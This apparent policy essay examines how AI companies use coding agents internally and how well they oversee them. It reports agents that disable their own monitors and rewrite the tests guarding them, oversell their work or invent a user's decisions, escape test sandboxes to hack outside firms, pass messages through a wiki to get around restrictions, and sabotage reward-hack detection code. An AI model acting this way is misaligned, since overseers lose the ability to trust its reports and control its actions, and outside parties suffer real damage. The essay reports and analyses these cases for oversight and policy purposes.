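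Replacing the test was arguably worse than removing the monitor, because anyone who relied on the tests would have seen them pass. Bounded use depends on people setting the test in advance, which doesn't work if the agent can rewrite it. The obvious remedy is to keep tests and monitors where agents can't change them. SMARTmania reports that OpenAI does this for Codex, its main coding agent, by running the monitor in the service that handles the model's requests. Monitoring is easier to turn off in evaluations, where the software has to allow unmonitored runs because OpenAI doesn't require monitoring for weaker models.

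### How often agents do this

A handful of disclosed cases is weak evidence of how often agents do such things. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives one estimate, based on 8,600 real coding sessions from the public SWE-chat collection and the researchers' own use of agents. They looked for two behaviours. "Monitor evasion" means weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission, for example by merging code that needed approval. "Overselling" means giving the user a false picture of how complete or well tested the work is. The two October cases would probably fit both definitions.

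Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. A case was severe if the misbehaviour was blatant or had serious consequences. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a design, but a faulty tool returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a choice for every question and saved the choices as the user's decisions.

At these rates, a team that ran 1,000 sessions a week would see about 19 severe cases of monitor evasion. But an AI model judged the sessions, and because the behaviour is rare, about half of the reported cases would be false if the judge wrongly flagged 1% of clean sessions. The researchers had a second model argue against every severe verdict to reduce such errors. They also warn against comparing models, since each handled different work.

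OpenAI's earlier figures for its own staff look more reassuring. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because employees were deliberately testing the system. Even if the total was only 20 million, that is about one session in 20,000, or 1/380 of the rate of severe monitor evasion in SWE-chat.

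Differences in definition probably account for much of that gap. An agent that merges code without approval might count as severe in the SWE-chat study but not trigger an alert at OpenAI. No real session reached OpenAI's highest alert level in those five months, but that level is meant for rare events such as coherent scheming, and OpenAI didn't give it to the October cases either. Agents could therefore have sometimes switched off their own oversight without triggering a top-level alert. The monitor did flag every incident that employees had reported separately, although employees can report only what they notice.

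Counts of disclosed incidents are even less reliable. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reports that two outside researchers searching the internet found 15,000 edits by OpenAI agents on a German wiki. The agents had used the site to exchange messages about getting around restrictions. OpenAI had known about the incident, which dated from May, and had declined to disclose it. A rise in published incidents could therefore mean that agents are misbehaving more, that monitoring has improved, or that companies are more willing to disclose them.

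### The Hugging Face attack and other failures in tests

The best-known incident involved agents that were being tested for hacking ability, not working as programmers. OpenAI ran the test in July 2026 in an environment it believed was sealed. It had turned off its models' usual safeguards because it expected the environment to contain the agents, Business Standard reports. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR found in an August report that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack and that they communicated through their own message board.

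The attack was a scope violation that the agents seem to have committed to game the test and get a better result. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the scoring worked. Redwood Research, another group that OpenAI brought in, called the behaviour score-seeking and found no sign of a longer-term scheme, according to Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

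Anthropic disclosed three breaches of outside organisations that month. Its models too were working without their normal safeguards against hacking, and in one case an outside contractor had set up the test wrongly and left it connected to the internet (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during its own hacking tests. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the others came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The actions included attempts to create false identities online and to put malicious code into a public software project. The Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for its test.

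These incidents are mainly evidence about containment, because engineers at several organisations overestimated how well they had confined the models or how well they understood what the models would do with their access. Companies rely on similar barriers when agents write code. The incidents are poor evidence of how often an agent will misbehave when someone asks it to fix a training program, because the testers had asked for attacks and removed safeguards that a working agent would normally have.

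Anthropic's explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour was that the model assumed it was in a simulation, and continued to assume this despite evidence that it was on the real internet. The same mistake could happen in ordinary work. A model trained in thousands of artificial environments will usually be right to assume it is in one. If it makes the same assumption while working on a company's live systems, it may treat real damage as part of an exercise.

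### From cheating on tests to sabotage

METR spent three weeks in 2025 testing OpenAI's o3 before its release. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* reports that o3 gamed the scoring in about 1% to 2% of test cases. In one, it made a program appear extremely fast even though the program did little or no real calculation.

In November 2025 Anthropic tested whether learning to cheat could lead a model to worse behavior. Its paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, concerns reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. "Reward hacking" means earning the reward without doing what the trainers intended. The researchers first gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on programming tasks from Claude's training that they knew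 a model could cheat on.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers had expected. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code that detects reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code in 12% of attempts. The detection tests it wrote were 65% as effective as those an ordinary model wrote.

The result matters for an AI company whose models write its code, including its safety code, because a model that had learned to cheat could weaken the tools the company would use to detect the cheating. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but much of its misbehaviour on longer programming tasks remained. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting was more effective. It cheated just as much, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The researchers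 attribute this to the model no longer associating cheating with being malicious.

However, they had taught the model how to cheat and chosen tasks that allowed it. The experiment shows that cheating can develop into sabotage, but the 12% is not an estimate of how often this happens with Claude or any other model in normal use.

Researchers have since seen sabotage in models they had not prepared in this way. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code while acting as agents in invented high-stakes situations. Such scenarios can show what a model is capable of, but their designers search for situations that bring out bad behaviour, and these are very different from an engineer's normal requests.

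If sabotage did occur at work, a developer would hope to find it in the model's written reasoning. OpenAI reported in its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, though this finding came mostly from tests that instructed the model to do so. In OpenAI's tests overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate restrictions. A newer model could therefore commit fewer violations that are each harder to catch.

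### Pauses and new controls

Both companies stopped some of their work after these incidents.

| Company and time | Work that stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before 20 July | Internal use of the long-running model | Limited use under a new monitor |
| OpenAI, from 20 July | Many training and research runs in which models used tools, including two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
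| Anthropic, summer | Hacking tests of unreleased models, and several weeks of training in higher-risk environments | Most training resumed by the end of August, with some environments still closed |
| OpenAI, late September | Training of its most advanced models | Training resumed in October without internet access |
| OpenAI, late September | The planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | No public release |

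OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) admits that the company had not been monitoring all training runs in which models used tools and had concentrated on those it considered most dangerous. Since August it has required monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, the system contacts staff, who are expected to pause the run unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

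OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. That is a lot for a company short of chips, but human review on the same scale would cost much more.

The October cases happened after OpenAI introduced these rules. Neither got the top rating, which alerts the security team immediately. OpenAI has since instructed Auto-Review, the program that checks all internal Codex use, to block attempts to disable monitoring. It had already expected Auto-Review to block attempts to get round security measures, and people discovered the gap only when an agent exploited it. OpenAI also plans to require a written safety case for the monitoring of every category of workload and to automatically shut down any workload that falls short.

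The September pause followed a smaller escape. An agent being trained in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection reached an outside company's chatbot. OpenAI had cut many connections after the Hugging Face attack but had kept some to services for logging in and recording data. It then had other agents attack its training environments, and they found weaknesses that gave limited internet access in almost every one of those services. In October the company decided to train its most advanced models without internet access until it has adequate safeguards.

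This limit is stronger than a rule about permitted actions because it doesn't depend on predicting what a model will try. But it covers only training. Agents that write code for OpenAI's staff still need access to company systems, the same systems that the agents changed in October.

Engadget reports that OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had reportedly shown more deception in internal tests than its predecessors. Cancelling the launch of a finished product is an expensive precaution, but it doesn't in itself prevent the company from using the model internally.

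Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security standards before returning to its previous work. Nolan says these moves began in April, so the breaches disclosed in July can't have been the only reason. Anthropic also built a monitor that blocks suspected escape attempts and ends the task before alerting a person. The monitor acts faster than OpenAI's 30-minute procedure, but it will interrupt more legitimate work if it makes mistakes.

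### Where the restricted computing went

On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it limited the model to more secure research environments. OpenAI later published figures on how this affected the computing allocated to reinforcement learning. In the week after the restriction, the allocation to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the fall.

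Those percentages have different bases. If A is the computing that Astra-class models used just before the restriction, and B is what the other models used, then

0.172B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592A

so B was about 2.9 times A. Astra-class models therefore went from about a quarter of this computing to about a tenth, and the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers who couldn't use their chips for Astra evidently found other work for them.

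The restriction served its immediate purpose of moving much of the work away from the model that OpenAI considered most dangerous, but it barely reduced the total amount of training and experimentation. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes the figures as measuring what a restriction achieves inside one company that wanted it to work. A less willing company could presumably move its computing just as easily, with less regard for the restriction's purpose.

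The figures cover one week and only part of OpenAI's research. They also start from an unusually low level because OpenAI had already cut back Astra's training in July. Most of the Astra computing between 20 July and 6 August was for testing safety and security improvements, so some of the work displaced in August may have been safety work. Equal amounts of computing also don't produce equal progress, since researchers may learn much less about how to build the next model from an experiment on a weaker one.

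In the earlier restriction, on 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments, and computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply. Researchers could not avoid that shutdown by choosing another model. Controls on infrastructure shared by all of a company's models can slow its research, rather than mostly redirecting it as controls on one model do.

### Caution that follows failure

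The pauses support Karnofsky's belief that developers would be cautious. Both companies stopped valuable work when they discovered a danger, even though they were competing closely, and each gave up more than a week of some of its most advanced training. They may have sacrificed less than it seems, because both paused during the same summer and neither necessarily lost much ground to the other.

But the companies had allowed each of these uses before it went wrong. Karnofsky's prediction assumes that developers can recognise an unsafe use in advance. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have thought that a request to copy some code could lead to the removal of a safety monitor. The request looked like thousands of other everyday jobs, but it wasn't clearly safe when judged by the worst possible output, because the agent could change both the monitor and the test that protected it.

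The October cases support Tallinn's argument more strongly than the Hugging Face attack does. They happened during routine programming by models that OpenAI had already released to the public, with no hacking test involved and no safeguards disabled. Even so, they fall far short of the disasters he feared. The monitor in the Sol case kept its records, OpenAI discovered both changes within weeks, and no model is known to have used the lapse to improve itself.

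The substitution figures support both Karnofsky's and Tallinn's views. If a company can put most of its restricted chips to other uses, it loses less by being careful than its managers might fear, which makes Karnofsky's careful developer more believable. The same flexibility also lets a company be careful with one model and still advance quickly towards the next, as Tallinn would have expected.

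Both companies kept using AI programmers, and after each failure so far they have given their agents another job. OpenAI used agents to search its training environments for weaknesses, and it expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

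## Thresholds, laws and outside assessments of internal use

Karnofsky's answer to Tallinn let the development team judge which uses of an unfinished AGI are clearly safe. Other people now have some say. AI companies have committed to extra precautions at published thresholds, legislators have written rules that mention internal use, and outside evaluators have begun working in the companies' offices. But the developers still supply nearly all the facts that everyone else relies on.

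### Company thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability that a company names in advance, along with the precautions it will take when its AI reaches that level. For AI research, the leading companies look for AI that greatly speeds up the work and AI that can do the work by itself. OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat the first as a lower threshold and the second as a higher one, while Anthropic treats them as two ways of meeting a single threshold.

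| Framework | Speeding up research | Automating research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | As useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI use has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
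| Anthropic, 2026 | Two years' progress in one | Can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, at competitive cost |

OpenAI's 2025 edition requires stronger security for AI at the lower level. If AI reaches the higher level, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind tied its levels mainly to protecting the model from theft. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note that Google DeepMind also gives examples of precautions for important internal uses where a model might undermine human control.

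In an amendment to its share prospectus on 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that its threshold had been met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement. The company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. The day before the amendment, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the threshold can concern the pace of progress across a series of models.

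Anthropic compares its progress with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen under those conditions. If its models would otherwise gain 15 points a year on some index of ability, they would have to gain 30 to meet the threshold. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the difference, and the trend must be likely to bring even greater acceleration. Doubling each researcher's output is not enough. If labour has a weight of one-third and the elasticity of substitution is 1, as in one row of the earlier table, a company has to multiply its labour by eight to double its research.

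Anthropic's August risk report estimated the speedup at less than twofold. METR read the unredacted version and calculated 1.97 from the report's figures. It thought the company could plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. METR's later assessment put the pace of improvement at about twice (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR then wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already, according to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement).

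With a range that wide, the difference between 1.97 and 2 means nothing, and the date of the declaration had to be a matter of judgement. Anthropic was right to let expectations count, because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. The company admitted to investors on 2 November that it had in the past noticed one only afterwards. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic redacted METR's evidence about future models and the filing doesn't include the models' names, the expected speedup or a date.

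The declaration commits Anthropic mainly to watching more closely. Zinner describes a plan to record all critical development work and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. The company also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment and risk reports that outsiders review. None of these measures requires the company to use Claude less. Anthropic has stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

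### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Their provisions on internal use are nearly identical. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must follow the plan, and it must review its precautions before releasing a model or using one "extensively internally". But as Delaney and colleagues point out, neither state sets a minimum standard for the plan's contents.

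| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reports on internal use | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Confidential summary, normally every three months | General safety framework, with a detailed report only once a model is on the market |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Who checks the company's account | Nobody independent | Nobody independent | External evaluators, for models the code covers |

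Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California also protects employees who work on these risks and report concerns, while New York makes developers register with its Department of Financial Services.

Under California law, a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring in October 2026 came close to that description. Whether they fit it depends on whether they were deceptive and how much the risk rose, which OpenAI would be the first to judge.

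Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists the law among the regulatory requirements for third-party evaluation. The annual audit can catch a company that ignores its framework, but a company that follows a weak one may well pass.

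Kwon and Casper, writing in January 2026, found three gaps in the American and European rules, one of which is uncertain scope. Neither state defines "extensively", so a company can move from trying out a model to depending on it with no clear point at which the duty to review begins. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 has a larger gap. Its main sanction is a ban on deployment, which it defines as giving access to someone outside the company, so a developer could use a dangerous model internally for years without triggering the ban.

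Timing is another gap. Suppose a company assesses a system in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company decides whether any change was large enough to report. Even a quarterly report filed on time can come too late. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally in secret for six weeks, from 24 February 2026 until it announced the system on 7 April.

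Regulators still receive only summaries, not the underlying test results, and they can't ask for details of a system they don't know exists. Not knowing that a system exists is less of a problem with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which openly discuss their unreleased models, than it would be with a developer that had never released anything. With the well-known companies, regulators are more likely to lack specifics, such as which model has permission to change the training code.

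### Whether the EU Act covers a model used only inside a company

The EU AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Its code of practice, which binds only the companies that sign it, treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories must protect against sabotage by their own models and describe how they use each model to develop, oversee or evaluate others. Lawyers can still dispute whether any of these requirements apply to a model that its developer uses only internally.

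The argument that the EU AI Act does not cover internal use starts from Article 2, which applies the Act to general-purpose models when a provider places them on the market. A company that keeps a model to itself does not seem to have placed it on the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

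Kwon and Casper read the Act more broadly. An AI system is a model combined with the software that lets people use it. Under Article 3, a company can put a system into service "for own use". According to Recital 97, a provider that builds its model into a system and puts that system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market. A coding agent needs tools and access to a codebase, so most internal uses would count. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think work on a company's next commercial model should not qualify.

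Their reading is the stronger one for the most capable models. Recital 97 also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, and it is hard to call an AI company's next model inessential to its products. But the recital also excludes models that a company uses solely for research, development and prototyping before placing them on the market. A developer could claim this exclusion for a model that only helps to build its successor, though less easily for one that also works on the company's live systems. A recital guides interpretation and doesn't create duties by itself, and Delaney and colleagues consider the Act's application to internal use less clear than that of the state laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for California and the EU, applies to internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when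 a model circumvents oversight.

### What an internal-use report should contain

Since the laws leave the contents of these reports largely to the companies, researchers have proposed their own templates. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to consider two threats, an AI system that misbehaves on its own initiative and an employee who steals or misuses a model. For each, the developer would present evidence as a detective might:

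- **Means:** what the AI could do, judged by its test scores, its contribution to real research and its ability to hide its reasoning
- **Motive:** whether it tends to misbehave, judged by logs of past incidents and by tests that tempt it when it appears to be unobserved
- **Opportunity:** what its permissions allow, and how well the monitoring stands up to deliberate attack

OpenAI's October cases show why it helps to consider motive and opportunity separately. The agents' motive, if they had one, is still unclear, but they had the opportunity because they could edit code that contained their own monitors. A developer can remove that opportunity without first working out the motive.

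The proposal also improves on the quarterly timetable, because developers would write a new report whenever they started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. But it leaves out ordinary mistakes. If an agent got a training program wrong because the task was too hard, the report could omit the error even if it damaged the next model.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts the information into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Two of its questions are central to the disagreement between Karnofsky and Tallinn: how long models usually work without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The answers would reveal far more about whether use is bounded or open-ended than the percentage of code that AI writes.

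Companies have reasons not to answer. Competitors who learned of a sudden shift of computing towards internal use could infer that a new model is coming and speed up their own work. A hostile person or a misaligned model could use details of the safeguards to evade them. Frequent benchmarking also takes staff time and chips. In response, the paper argues that companies can publish summaries, delay releasing sensitive facts and give the rest to regulators or trusted outsiders. Companies could repeat the benchmarks after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

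Summaries protect secrets but can mislead. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers could not have discovered this from the public version alone.

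### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded assessor has roughly the same access as an employee and usually works in the developer's offices. METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. He found that changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made the monitor much less likely to check it. An outside test of the finished model would almost certainly have missed this flaw, which METR called "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure.

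METR and Redwood Research had poor access in the next assessment, when they spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors continuously examine how a developer monitors its internal agents, how it limits what they can do, and how well aligned the models are. The assessors would publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that were merely embarrassing. Serious unresolved problems would go to the developer's board and eventually to a government body.

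Developers object that evaluators will learn trade secrets, sometimes by overhearing a conversation. The usual precautions are supervised access, company-owned devices and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. Senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before they take paid work from certain banks they have supervised. Working on site may even be more secure than testing remotely, because remote testing requires the company to send credentials over the internet, where a thief could steal and use them.

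Outside assessments also take time. Engineers have to arrange access and answer questions, and the few qualified evaluators must put aside other work. Standard contracts and a single contact person would help. Serious accidents cause delays too, and OpenAI has said the Hugging Face attack brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Finding one serious flaw early could save as much time as many evaluations take.

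The legal and reputational objection is harder to answer. Evaluators may find things a company would prefer to hide, and a court might order them to hand over their records. As long as assessment is voluntary, only companies that accept it take these risks. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers must largely accept them, since the purpose of assessment is to expose problems. They also mention contracts that would let a developer withdraw before publication, but a developer could use such a clause to suppress the findings that matter most.

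Amodei and Altman both promised employee-like access in September 2026, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) noted that the accord left open who would pay the evaluators, how much access they would get and to whom they would report.

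The companies then settled those questions in their own contracts. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR had begun work under the new arrangement. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, with Apollo's at OpenAI, from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

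| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Access set by what each assessment needs |
| Publication | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Two reports, with no redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable |
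| Redactions | Narrowly defined, and METR can dispute them publicly | Can cover the evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo can explain the effect |

Apollo will examine, among other things, whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz argues that the agreements are valuable but fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised, and that Goodfire's part looks like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He is right about the access, based on the published terms. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to what Altman promised, but Anthropic's other evaluators have much narrower rights, and those on the lowest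 of its three tiers need the company's approval to publish.

Redaction remains the main weakness of outside assessments, even when assessors have good access. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's redactions make METR's work on research speed harder to check. He defended them by arguing that revealing what drives the speedup could help other developers go faster, which would increase the danger METR was warning about. The argument is serious, and it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests. Outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

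That trust depends on the evaluators' independence. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. It will pay Accenture for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that no one who does other significant business with a developer should assess that developer. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

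Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. They can read logs on their own, but may need an employee to point out which logs are missing. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones, CNBC reported.
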